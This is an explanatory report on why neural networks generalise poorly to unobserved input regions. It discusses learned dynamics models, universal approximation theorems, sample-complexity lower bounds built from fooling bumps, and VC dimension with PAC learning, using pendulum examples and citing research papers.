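# Why neural networks generalise poorly to inputs their training data did not cover

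## What a network learns from examples, and what a learned dynamics model is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the function's outputs roughly match known examples. Networks trained this way recognise images, translate text and forecast the weather. They usually do well on new inputs that resemble their examples, but often do badly on inputs that don't. Theorems from around 1990 show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, so the form of the function does not make this failure inevitable.

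A learned dynamics model is a network that predicts how a physical system, such as a pendulum, a robot or the atmosphere, will change. These models are useful for studying poor generalisation because the same laws of motion apply in conditions the training data did not cover, so researchers can often compute or measure the right answer there and compare it with the network's prediction.

### Networks and training

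A network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. This report counts the bias as one of the weights. The usual function today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max{t, 0}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a feedforward network as one whose neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer taking its inputs only from the layer before.

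With one input x and one layer of m neurons, the whole network is

f(x) = c + a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘx + bₘ).

Each term is a straight line with a single bend at x = −b/w. Two neurons can make a ramp, such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is zero for negative x, rises to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. Changing the weights moves the bends and tilts the pieces between them, and more neurons allow more bends, so the graph can follow a curve quite closely. With several inputs, the graph becomes a surface made of flat facets. Without the nonlinear step that creates the bends, any stack of layers reduces to one linear formula plus a constant, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

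A network's architecture is its number of layers and neurons and the wiring between them. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that one architecture can compute with different weights, and training picks one of them.

To make the choice, training needs examples: inputs x₁, …, xₘ with their correct outputs y₁, …, yₘ. It also needs a loss function L that puts a number on how wrong an output is, such as the squared difference. The training error is the average loss,

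(1/m) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₘ), yₘ)].

Gradient descent, the standard algorithm, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect this average, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The average depends on the values of f only at the training inputs, so two networks that agree at those inputs have the same average however much they differ between or beyond them. The other factors that determine which network training produces are called inductive bias. They include the architecture, the starting weights and the algorithm.

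### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and unobserved

Theory usually treats the examples as independent draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. The quantity of interest is the expected error, which is the average loss on new draws from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between the expected error and the training error.

An example from Petersen and Zech shows how much depends on the word "same". Someone wants to predict the quality of a coffee from features such as its price, acidity and roast. They collect data by tasting a sample of coffees, but never buy any that costs less than €1, so the data can't show how good cheap coffee is. The expected error can still be low, because a person who avoided cheap coffee while collecting the data will presumably continue to avoid it. Petersen and Zech use the example as reassurance,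 to explain how a guarantee can hold for every distribution, including very lopsided ones. That reassurance no longer holds when someone with different buying habits uses the predictor.

Test inputs are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. An unobserved region is a part of the input space with few or no training examples. Out-of-distribution inputs can lie outside unobserved regions, though people often use the term as if they couldn't. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests, each on a group of materials removed from the training data, such as everything containing a given element. On one large database, a graph-based network predicted the energy of formation with an R² above 0.95 (1 would be perfect) for 85%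 of the removed elements. The models described each element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so the compounds of a removed element mostly lay among those of neighbouring elements. Predictions were poor for a few elements, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Across the study, the tests with poor results consisted mainly of materials outside the region covered by the training data, and on these tests more training data or longer training helped little and sometimes made predictions worse. A good score on an out-of-distribution test is therefore weak evidence that a model generalises to unobserved regions unless someone has checked that the test inputs lie in them.

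An unobserved region can lie outside the range of the data or in a gap within it. Predictions in a gap are not necessarily more reliable. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes models whose training distribution allowed only the input values 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at those two values, but each behaved differently in between.

"Within the range" is usually defined using the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. This works well for two or three variables but not for many. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will probably fall outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about ten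 trillion at d = 100. The paper also reports that, using just 30 of the 512 internal features of a trained image network, about 1% of the test images from the standard ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of its training images. Image networks classify such test images well, so lying outside the hull cannot be what makes a network fail. For inputs with many dimensions, it is more useful to ask whether there are training examples nearby, in a description of the input that suits the task.

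### Three parts of the error, and the assumption they share

When a trained network makes errors, there are three places to look. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, take the expected error in excess of the best possible predictor's and split it into a sum:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best function in the hypothesis class, so it is large when the architecture cannot represent a good predictor. Estimation error arises because training minimises the average loss over a finite sample instead of the true average, and it is large when there are too few examples to single out a good function. Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm stops short of the lowest training error available.

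A larger hypothesis class lowers the approximation error because it contains better functions, but it raises the estimation error because it also contains more functions that fit the sample by luck. VC dimension, a measure of how rich a class is, makes this trade-off exact. More examples reduce the estimation error. Theory most often leaves out the optimisation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), sorts the analyses into three approaches, two of which assume that this error is zero. Many theorems about networks are therefore about an ideal minimiser of the training error, which gradient descent may not find.

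All three terms are averages over a single distribution, the one that produced the training examples. A region to which that distribution gives zero probability adds nothing to any of them. All three could vanish and the network could still be wrong everywhere in that region. Zhao writes the missing piece as an extra term. If P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution a network meets in use, then

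error under Q = error under P + the price of moving from P to Q,

and the three-part split deals only with the error under P.

A common kind of guarantee bounds the increase in error out of distribution using a measure of the distance between P and Q. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) shows that such guarantees are weak when the shift is large. Suppose the training inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, and the test inputs fill a cube whose sides are longer by δ. The distance then grows like δ√d, so the same small δ produces a distance ten times as large in 100 dimensions as in one. Because this distance is fixed, the bound on the out-of-distribution error stays above zero even if the in-distribution error falls to zero. Networks sometimes do much better than these bounds suggest, and the paper proves this for certain very smooth functions. But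 the proof requires an assumption about the function itself, which scores on in-distribution data cannot establish.

### Dynamics models and rollouts

A dynamics model is a function

s′ = f(s, a),

where s is the state of a system at one moment, a is the action taken (a motor command, say), and s′ is the state one time step later. The state has to contain whatever the future depends on. For a pendulum that means the angle and the angular velocity, because a photograph of a pendulum at 5° does not reveal which way it is moving. Some systems have no action, and then f depends on s alone. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a fuller version with a random disturbance added, and with sensors that may show only part of the state. In that case the model has to predict the next observation from the history of earlier ones. Models that an agent uses to predict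 or plan, often working from camera images, go by the name of world models.

A learned dynamics model is trained in the ordinary way. Researchers record a trajectory, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …, and cut it into steps. Each pair (sₜ, aₜ) is an input, sₜ₊₁ is the correct output, and the algorithm lowers the average one-step error. A recording of a thousand steps yields a thousand examples, but they are far from independent because each begins where the previous one ended.

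To look further ahead, the user feeds the model its own outputs. The result is a rollout:

ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀), ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁), ŝ₃ = f(ŝ₂, a₂), …

Only the first step of a rollout starts from a measured state. Each later step takes the model's previous prediction as input, and if these predictions drift, the inputs may soon be unlike any state in the training data. A model can have a tiny one-step error on recorded states and still produce poor rollouts.

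Dynamics models also make it easier to tell why a network fails on new inputs. In many applications, the correct answer for a given input changes along with the distribution of inputs, as when a hospital revises how it diagnoses a disease. But a pendulum obeys the same law at 170° as at 5°, so as long as nobody alters the apparatus, only the inputs change, and an outdated rule cannot explain a failure at 170°.

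### Why trajectory data are uneven

Examples taken from trajectories can't be spread evenly across a physical system's states, because one can't place the system in any state at will. It reaches a state only by passing through others, and its path depends on who or what chooses the actions. Often a human demonstrator or an existing controller chooses them while doing the task in the normal way. Exploring more widely with real machines is slow and expensive, as Zhu notes, and may break something.

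Random actions are a poor remedy for narrow training data. According to *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a robot that acts at random mostly stays in one place, while expert controllers produce trajectories that are all alike. The paper combined data from both, and repeated each random action several times in a row so that the robot would move further. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same contrast for a simulated four-legged walker, where the random agent explored only the area around its starting state and the expert went straight to where the reward was highest.

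The resulting unevenness can be severe. *StateCraft* (2026) measured it for a world model trained on recordings of clicks through a computer's folders. A session of twenty trajectories, each 300 actions long, reached on average 9.6% of the folders in its file system. The share fell from 63% at the top level to about 1% seven levels down.

Counting each variable separately can hide such holes. Data has marginal coverage if each variable's values appear somewhere in it, and joint coverage if their combinations do. For a robot that must avoid moving obstacles, *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) divided an obstacle's distance, angle, speed and heading into bins and counted how many bins contained an example. Almost 100% did when up to three variables were combined, but 62.21% did when all four were. More than a third of the full combinations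 therefore had no example, even in computer-generated data.

*SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains a dynamics model for quadrotor drones, scored its data sets on their coverage of states and actions and on the variety of the motions and of the drones' physical parameters. Prediction error fell as the score rose. But the data sets also increased in size as coverage improved, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better coverage and how much from more data.

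A pendulum illustrates all of this, and its states can be plotted in two dimensions. Suppose we release a pendulum with very little friction from various angles between 5° and 10°, and record a few swings each time. We then plot each recorded moment as a point, with angle on the horizontal axis and angular velocity on the vertical axis. One swing traces a closed loop around the centre, and all the swings together fill a ring. Large swings, the pendulum balanced upside down, and the pendulum going over the top all lie outside the ring. The hole in the middle covers the states where the pendulum hangs still or sways by a degree or two. The recordings contain many moments when the angle is zero, as the pendulum passes the bottom at full speed, and many when the speed is zero, as it turns round, but none when both are zero.

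A test set held back from these recordings comes from the same ring, so its average error, however small, includes no measurements from the hole or from outside the ring.

Evidence about such regions comes from proofs, controlled experiments and records of systems in use. A proof covers every network and data set that meets its assumptions, but doesn't settle other cases. In a controlled experiment, researchers remove a known part of the training data and measure the error there. This links the error to the missing data, but only for the systems they tested. Records of systems in use include those of weather models forecasting storms stronger than any in their training data. These records show errors at full scale and with real consequences, but researchers did not choose which data to leave out, so other causes of error are harder to rule out.

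## Universal approximation theorems and the number of samples they leave out

When a network trained on recordings of small pendulum swings goes wrong on large ones, the universal approximation theorems from around 1990 mostly rule out the explanation that no network of its kind can represent the right function. These theorems concern only the approximation error in the three-part split of the error, and none of them involves data. Later theorems that do involve data show that a small network can represent some functions that no algorithm could recover from a realistic number of examples, if the answer has to be accurate everywhere.

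### What the theorems prove

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the best-known version. It applies to networks whose fixed nonlinear function σ is continuous and sigmoidal, which means that σ(t) approaches 1 for large positive t and 0 for large negative t. Take any continuous function f on the d-dimensional unit cube, where each of the d inputs lies between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0. Then there is a network with one layer of neurons,

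G(x) = a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ·σ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. (Here w·x means each input times its weight, added up.) The number of neurons m depends on f and ε. The theorem puts no upper limit on it, or on the size of the weights.

In the same year, *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved this for any closed and bounded set of inputs, and for functions σ that may jump, provided they never decrease. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) then showed that, apart from some technical requirements, one layer of neurons is enough if and only if σ is not a polynomial. A cubic σ fails, for example, because every neuron then computes a polynomial of degree three at most, and so does any sum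 of neurons, however many there are. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem covers it.

The biases are necessary too. Leshno and colleagues give the example of neurons that compute sin(wx) with no bias. These are all odd functions, meaning that g(−x) = −g(x), and no sum of odd functions comes close to cos x between −1 and 1.

For a single input and ReLU neurons, the proof needs nothing beyond straight lines. Three neurons make a tent:

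T(x) = [ReLU(x − a + h) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − h)] / h.

This tent function is zero up to a − h, rises in a straight line to 1 at a, falls in a straight line to zero at a + h, and stays there because the three slopes cancel. To approximate f on an interval, we place grid points a distance h apart, centre a tent on each, multiply it by the value of f at that point, and add up the results. Between two neighbouring grid points, only their two tents are above zero, and the heights of those tents add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the two neighbouring values of f and traces the straight line between them. If h is small enough, a continuous function on a closed interval changes by less than ε over any distance h, so the network is within ε of f everywhere on the interval.

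The pull of gravity on a pendulum, for example, is proportional to the sine of its angle. Ten straight pieces of equal width match the sine to within 0.013 from hanging down to upright, and ten neurons are enough to produce them. For several inputs, Leshno and colleagues approximate f by a sum of functions that each depend on a single weighted total of the inputs, then treat each function as a one-dimensional problem.

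The tent construction needs the value of f at every grid point. If the recordings have a gap, the values there have to come from somewhere else. Universality does not supply them, because networks can closely approximate both f and any other continuous function that differs from f only inside the gap. Hornik and colleagues also proved that one layer of n neurons can match any n values at n distinct inputs. A large enough network can therefore always fit the examples perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the rest of the input space.

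### What the theorems leave open

Cybenko's proof assumes that networks cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't provide the weights or the number of neurons needed. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". VC dimension helps determine how many weights a network needs.

The theorems also don't show that training finds the weights. Leshno and colleagues note that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik and colleagues concluded from universality that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few neurons, or a target that the inputs don't fully determine. That list is right, but "inadequate learning" covers both optimisation error, which a better algorithm can fix, and estimation error, which a better algorithm can't fix if the examples don't single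 out a good function.

The theorems also cover only bounded regions. Van Nuland (2024) points out in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* that they don't prevent the error from growing exponentially, or faster, as the inputs get larger. Van Nuland asked which functions a network can approximate to within any ε over all inputs, however large. With ReLU, sigmoids and most other common activation functions, one layer of neurons is enough for every continuous function that tends to zero as the inputs grow in any direction. But such a network can't approximate sin x or eˣ over all inputs unless its activation function is tailored to them.

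A finite ReLU network has finitely many bends, so beyond the last one its graph is a straight line, while the sine keeps oscillating. The error grows without limit if the line slopes and reaches at least 1 if it is level, so no network of any size has a smaller worst error than one that always outputs zero. The same problem affects a pendulum that goes over the top if its recorded angle keeps increasing with each turn. Resetting the angle after each full turn keeps the range bounded, which avoids the problem.

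The number of layers also starts to matter when the inputs are unbounded. A smoothed version of the logical AND takes two inputs and equals 1 when both are at least 1 and 0 when either is negative. One layer of sigmoidal neurons can approximate it as closely as desired on any bounded region. Van Nuland proves that over the whole plane every such network is wrong by at least ¼ somewhere, although two layers are enough. This follows from adding the outputs at two points far from the origin, equally distant in opposite directions. In almost any direction, a sigmoidal neuron is on at one point and off at the other, so the sum for a one-layer network hardly depends on the direction, whereas the sum for the AND function is 1 along one diagonal and 0 along the other.

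### Average error and worst-case error

How many samples a task needs depends on how one measures the error. Write e(x) for the difference between a network's output and the right answer at the point x. On the unit cube, the Lᵖ norm of the error is

‖e‖ₚ = ( ∫ |e(x)|ᵖ dx )^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the average size of the error, and with p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error. Larger errors count for more as p increases, and p = ∞ gives the largest error anywhere in the cube, also called the uniform or worst-case error. Suppose a network is exactly right except in one thousandth of the cube, where it is off by 1. The norm of its error is 0.001 for p = 1, about 0.03 for p = 2, and 1 for p = ∞. In general, an error of 1 on a fraction v of the cube has norm v^(1/p).

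Training and testing usually measure average error, but a bound on worst-case error is much more useful when conditions change. If the error is below ε at every point of the cube, then the average error is below ε for every distribution of inputs in the cube. A small average error under the training distribution does not guarantee a small average error under a different one. For example, Cybenko proves that a network can classify inputs with its mistakes confined to as small a volume as desired, but the theorem does not control where that volume lies, so the error rate could be high if new inputs are concentrated there.

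A network's average error and its largest error can differ greatly even in easy problems. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. The samples covered the whole interval uniformly, so no region was unobserved in any ordinary sense.

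### A bump that the samples miss

The theory-to-practice gap is the difference between the accuracy networks of a given size can reach in principle and the accuracy any algorithm can guarantee from a given number of samples. Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter coined the term after standard training fell short of the theoretical rates in their experiments. Grohs and Voigtlaender's *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) proved that the gap exists.

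They consider functions that networks approximate well. A function f on the unit cube is approximable at rate n^(−α) if, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n non-zero weights is within n^(−α) of f at every point. The definition also limits the number of layers and the size of each weight. The larger α is, the fewer weights are needed for a given accuracy. With α = 2, 100 weights are enough to approximate f to within 0.0001, and 1,000 weights to within 0.000001.

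For neural networks, n samples are not always enough to determine n weights, and the error after N samples need not fall like N^(−α). By contrast, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m. The proof for networks uses a fooling function.

Suppose N sample points lie anywhere in the d-dimensional unit cube, with a small cube of side s centred on each. Together the small cubes fill a volume of at most N·sᵈ. If s is chosen so that this bound equals ½, at least half of the unit cube lies outside every small cube, and a cube of side s centred anywhere in that region contains no sample point. With a million samples in ten dimensions, s is about 0.23, so there are empty cubes almost a quarter as wide as the full range of each input.

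A small network can compute a bump in one of the empty cubes, meaning a function that rises to a peak at the cube's centre and is zero outside the cube. The network computes a tent for each input, adds the d tents, subtracts d − 1, and applies ReLU to the result. The output is 1 at the centre, where every tent equals 1, and zero wherever any tent is zero. In ten dimensions this takes 31 neurons. A narrower bump needs larger weights but no more neurons.

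The bump g, its negative −g and the zero function all equal zero at every sample point, so an algorithm that uses only the sample values must return the same answer for all three. But g and −g are a distance 2‖g‖ₚ apart, so the answer is at least ‖g‖ₚ away from one of them. This holds for any such algorithm, including gradient descent, even with unlimited computing time.

The argument also holds when an algorithm chooses each point based on the earlier values, as Berner and colleagues allow. As long as those values are all zero, the algorithm chooses the same points as it would for the zero function, and those points also leave some cubes empty. Choosing points at random doesn't help either, because any set of N points misses at least half of the possible bumps.

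What remains is to work out how large ‖g‖ₚ can be. The empty cube has a volume of about 1/N, so a bump of height 1 has an Lᵖ norm of about N^(−1/p). But the bump has to belong to the class, and this limits its height. Suppose that no weight may exceed 1 and that the networks have at most L layers. Then n weights can produce slopes of up to roughly nᵏ, where k is L/2 rounded down. Smaller networks are not steep enough to copy the bump and do little better than outputting zero, so to be approximable at rate n^(−α) the bump must be no higher than about n^(−α). A bump of height λ in a cube of side s has a slope of about λ/s. Setting λ/s = nᵏ and λ = n^(−α) and eliminating n gives λ = s^(α/(α + k)). Since s is about N^(−1/d), the error that no algorithm can avoid is at least a constant times

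N^(−r), with r = 1/p + (1/d)·α/(α + k).

That is a rough version of the proof by Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*. The fraction α/(α + k) is less than 1 for every α, so the rate r never exceeds 1/p + 1/d, however well small networks approximate the functions in the class.

In this argument the sample points may lie anywhere, and the empty cubes shrink slowly as N increases. But if a set of recordings leaves a region unobserved, more recordings of the same kind do not shrink it. A bump of fixed size fits inside that region, so no number of such recordings reduces the error the bump can cause.

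### How many samples a guarantee takes

For worst-case error, Grohs and Voigtlaender found the best possible rate exactly. It is at most 1/d, and it drops to zero if the number of layers has no limit, because deeper networks can be steeper and so allow taller bumps. For root-mean-square error, they proved that the rate can't exceed 3/2. Grohs and colleagues lowered this bound to 1/2 + 1/d, a large improvement when there are many inputs. It is not known whether the true limit is lower still, perhaps 1/p.

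At a rate r, halving the guaranteed error takes about 2^(1/r) times as many samples. With ten inputs, the rate for worst-case error is at most 1/10, so halving the error takes at least about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many samples. For root-mean-square error the rate is at most 0.6, so the factor is at least about 3. The table gives the factor for several numbers of inputs, using the highest rate that the bound 1/p + 1/d allows.

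| Number of inputs d | Worst-case error (p = ∞) | Root-mean-square error (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 |
| 21 | about 2 million | 3.5 |

A pendulum's state has two numbers, while a dynamics model for a robot arm with seven joints has 21 inputs (seven angles, seven angular velocities and seven motor commands). The table shows the limit for very large α. At ordinary values of α, the error falls more slowly as samples are added. With ten inputs, α = 2 and four layers, the worst-case rate is 1/20, so halving the error takes about a million times as many samples.

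Accuracy on average requires far fewer samples than accuracy at every input. Grohs and Voigtlaender also proved that for large α there are algorithms whose root-mean-square error falls almost as fast as N^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, though they warn that such an algorithm may be too slow to run. This partly explains how a network can score well on held-out examples and still be badly wrong in regions that take up so little volume that they barely affect the average. However, a rollout that passes through one of these regions carries the error into its later steps.

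Rates describe what happens as N grows and leave out the constants, so they don't give the number of samples for a particular task. Berner and colleagues worked out explicit numbers. They assume that the target is itself a ReLU network of known architecture, which makes the approximation error zero. To recover every such network to within 1/1024 at every point, with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d and weights no larger than c, an algorithm needs at least

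2ᵈ · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7 this comes to about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The network in question has only about 11,000 weights.

Much of the 10¹⁶⁰ comes from functions that no physical system resembles. With weights of up to 2 in seven layers of that width, a network's output can change by more than ten trillion from one corner of the cube to another, and the bound still requires an accuracy of 1/1024. A tighter limit on the weights greatly reduces the figure, but the bound still grows like (1/ε)ᵈ as the tolerance ε shrinks, and this growth comes from the empty cubes.

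In the same paper, Berner and colleagues tested ordinary training. For each setting, they created 40 "teacher" networks with random weights and trained "student" networks to copy them from between 100 and 100,000 samples. They varied the students' width, the batch size and the random seed, for a total of 8,640 training runs. The largest error was clearly above the average error throughout, and for networks with one input it seemed to level off as samples were added. In one case they examined closely, with 100 samples, the largest error was about 11 times the average and occurred at narrow spikes in the teacher that fell between samples. The same situation occurs in the proof, but here it arose from random weights rather than by design. The experiments used only one and three inputs, so they don't test how the number of samples needed grows with dimension.

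Some dynamics models take a whole function as input, such as the temperature at every point of the atmosphere, and return another function. Learning such a map is called operator learning, and networks designed for it include deep operator networks and the Fourier neural operator. A function has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so the term 1/d should vanish, and Grohs and colleagues prove that it does. The rate is at most 1/p, so halving the root-mean-square error (p = 2) can take four times the samples. For worst-case error over a suitable set of input functions, the rate is 0. More data may still reduce the error, but the guaranteed error falls more slowly than any power of N. The result for average error requires the inputs to vary in infinitely many independent ways, so it doesn't apply if, for instance, two numbers describe every initial state the model will receive.

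### What limits the conclusion

All these bounds concern the worst function in a class. Each algorithm does badly on at least one function, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether such functions are typical. Their proof applies only to ReLU networks, and they expect other activation functions to require new methods.

The theorems assume exact samples, but real measurements have noise. The negative results still hold, since an algorithm that can't recover a function from exact values won't recover it from noisy ones. But the favourable results, such as the rate near 1/2 for root-mean-square error, may be too optimistic for real data.

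The most important assumption is that nobody knows anything about the target except that networks approximate it well. Grohs and Voigtlaender make this a condition of their conclusion that deep learning is unsuitable where high uniform accuracy matters. Knowing more about the target can reduce the number of samples needed. Berner and colleagues give the example of a target that polynomials approximate efficiently. One could fit a polynomial to a manageable number of samples and then write it as a network.

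Physical laws often provide much stronger knowledge. If an engineer knows that a frictionless pendulum's angular acceleration is −c·sin(angle), with only the constant c unknown, one exact measurement at 5° determines the acceleration at 170°. The fooling argument does not apply here, because adding a bump to the law would take it outside the engineer's hypothesis class. A general-purpose network's hypothesis class contains the law both with and without the bump. If no training sample falls on the bump, only the network's inductive bias can favour one version over the other.

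## VC dimension as a limit on what networks represent and on the data they need

The engineer's hypothesis class in the pendulum example is so small that one measurement picks out the right function. A general-purpose network has a much richer class, so it needs more data. VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970, measures richness by the largest number of inputs a class can label in every possible way. When that number is large, a good fit to the examples is weak evidence that the network will generalise, because the class could have fitted almost any labels. A class with a small VC dimension fails to approximate many functions.

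### Shattering

The basic theory of VC dimension concerns functions that output only 0 or 1. A network with a numerical output becomes such a function if we replace positive outputs with 1 and all others with 0.

A set of m inputs has 2ᵐ possible labellings. A class of functions shatters the set if, for every labelling, the class contains a function that produces it. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

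Intervals on a line are a simple example. Each function in the class assigns 1 to the numbers between two endpoints and 0 to all others. Given two points x₁ < x₂, an interval can contain both, neither, only x₁ or only x₂, so the class shatters the pair. With a third point x₃ further right, no interval contains x₁ and x₃ without also containing x₂, so the labelling 1, 0, 1 is impossible. This is true of any three points, so the VC dimension is 2.

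Half-planes have VC dimension 3. Each function draws a straight line across the plane and gives 1 to one side and 0 to the other. If three points form a triangle, a line can cut off any one corner from the other two, and either side can be the one labelled 1, which makes six labellings. Lines that miss the triangle supply the remaining two. Four points always defeat the class. Either one of them lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the others, and no line separates it from all three, or they form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. (Half-planes can't shatter three points in a row either, but the definition asks for only one set of three that works.)

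In d dimensions, the VC dimension of half-spaces is d + 1, which is also the number of weights in a single neuron with d inputs. But VC dimension can exceed the number of weights. Petersen and Zech give an example with one weight, w, where the function outputs 1 when sin(wx) is at least zero. For any list of labels for the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, some w produces those labels, because the digits of w/π can encode the list, so the VC dimension is infinite.

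### From counting labellings to a guarantee

Write k for the VC dimension, since d is the number of inputs. On m points with m > k, the class produces fewer than 2ᵐ labellings. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that it produces far fewer, at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m ≥ k this sum is at most (em/k)ᵏ, with e ≈ 2.718. Intervals reach the limit exactly. On 10 points they produce 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 labellings, and on 100 points 5,051 out of about 10³⁰. The number of labellings can double with each added point only up to k points, and after that it grows like a power of m.

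A short proof of the lemma first shows that any collection of labellings shatters at least as many sets of points as it has labellings, counting the empty set. The proof is by induction on the number of labellings. A single labelling shatters the empty set. In a larger collection, some point p is labelled 0 by some labellings and 1 by others, and splitting the collection by p's label gives two smaller collections. By induction, the numbers of sets they shatter add up to at least the total number of labellings. None of these sets contains p, because p has the same label throughout each smaller collection. If both shatter a set S, the sum counts S twice, but the whole collection also shatters S with p added, which the sum has not counted, so it still shatters at least as many sets as the sum. With VC dimension k, no shattered set has more than k points, so there are at most as many labellings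 as sets of k or fewer points, which is the number the lemma's formula gives.

This count matters because training chooses a function after seeing the data. For a function fixed in advance, the training error is an average over m independent examples, and the probability that it differs from the expected error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For a class of N functions, the probability that at least one differs by that much is at most 2Ne^(−2mε²). But the class of functions a network can represent is infinite, so this bound is useless as it stands.

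Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by imagining a second sample of m examples from the same distribution. If a function's training error is far from its expected error, it is probably far from its error on the second sample too. Comparing the two samples involves only 2m inputs, so functions that agree on all of them can be counted as one. By the lemma, at most (2em/k)ᵏ different functions remain. That number grows like a power of m, while the probability that a given function has a large gap between its two sample errors shrinks exponentially, so with enough examples it is unlikely that any function has a large gap.

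Petersen and Zech state the result as follows. For m ≥ k, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, every function in the class satisfies

|expected error − training error| ≤ √(2k·ln(em/k)/m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

where the error is the fraction of wrong labels. Since this covers every function in the class at once, it doesn't matter which one training picks, or how. For half-planes and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.24 with 1,000 examples and 0.03 with 100,000.

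For large classes, the bound depends almost entirely on m/k, the number of examples per unit of VC dimension. The first term drops below 1 only when this ratio exceeds about 5.4, and at lower ratios the bound is vacuous. Getting the first term down to 0.1 takes a ratio of about 1,700.

There is also a lower bound. For any learning algorithm, some distribution exists on which, with probability at least 1/64, the expected error exceeds that of the best function in the class by more than √(k/(320m)). With ten examples per unit of VC dimension, this lower bound is about 2 percentage points, while the first term of the upper bound is 81. The constants differ greatly, but both expressions shrink like √(k/m), apart from a logarithm, so VC dimension controls how much data the worst distribution requires. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

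### The number of examples for a given error

Suppose we want an expected error within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorists call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples it takes is

(k + log(1/δ))/ε if some function in the class is perfect, and (k + log(1/δ))/ε² if not.

For half-planes and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and δ, that is 300 examples if some function makes no mistakes, or 30,000 if every function makes some. The first case needs fewer examples because a single mistake rules a function out. A function with error rate ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is small once m is several times 1/ε. In the second case, the algorithm has to tell apart error rates such as 30% and 31%. An observed error rate varies by about 1/√m by chance, so this takes on the order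 of 1/ε² examples.

As Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, the first formula had an extra factor of log(1/ε) from 1989 until Hanneke (2015) removed it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*. Minimising the training error doesn't always achieve the improved figure, but a majority vote among three such minimisers does.

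*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) sets out a proof that on the order of k/ε examples are necessary. The proof relies on rare inputs. It uses k points that the class shatters, where one point has probability 1 − 4ε and the other k − 1 share the remaining 4ε equally, so almost every example is the common point. Because the class shatters the set, the labels of the rare points in the training data carry no information about the labels of the others. The algorithm can only guess those, and on average it gets half of them wrong. An error below ε therefore requires examples of at least about half the rare points. Each example is a given rare point with probability only 4ε/(k − 1), so this takes on the order of k/ε examples.

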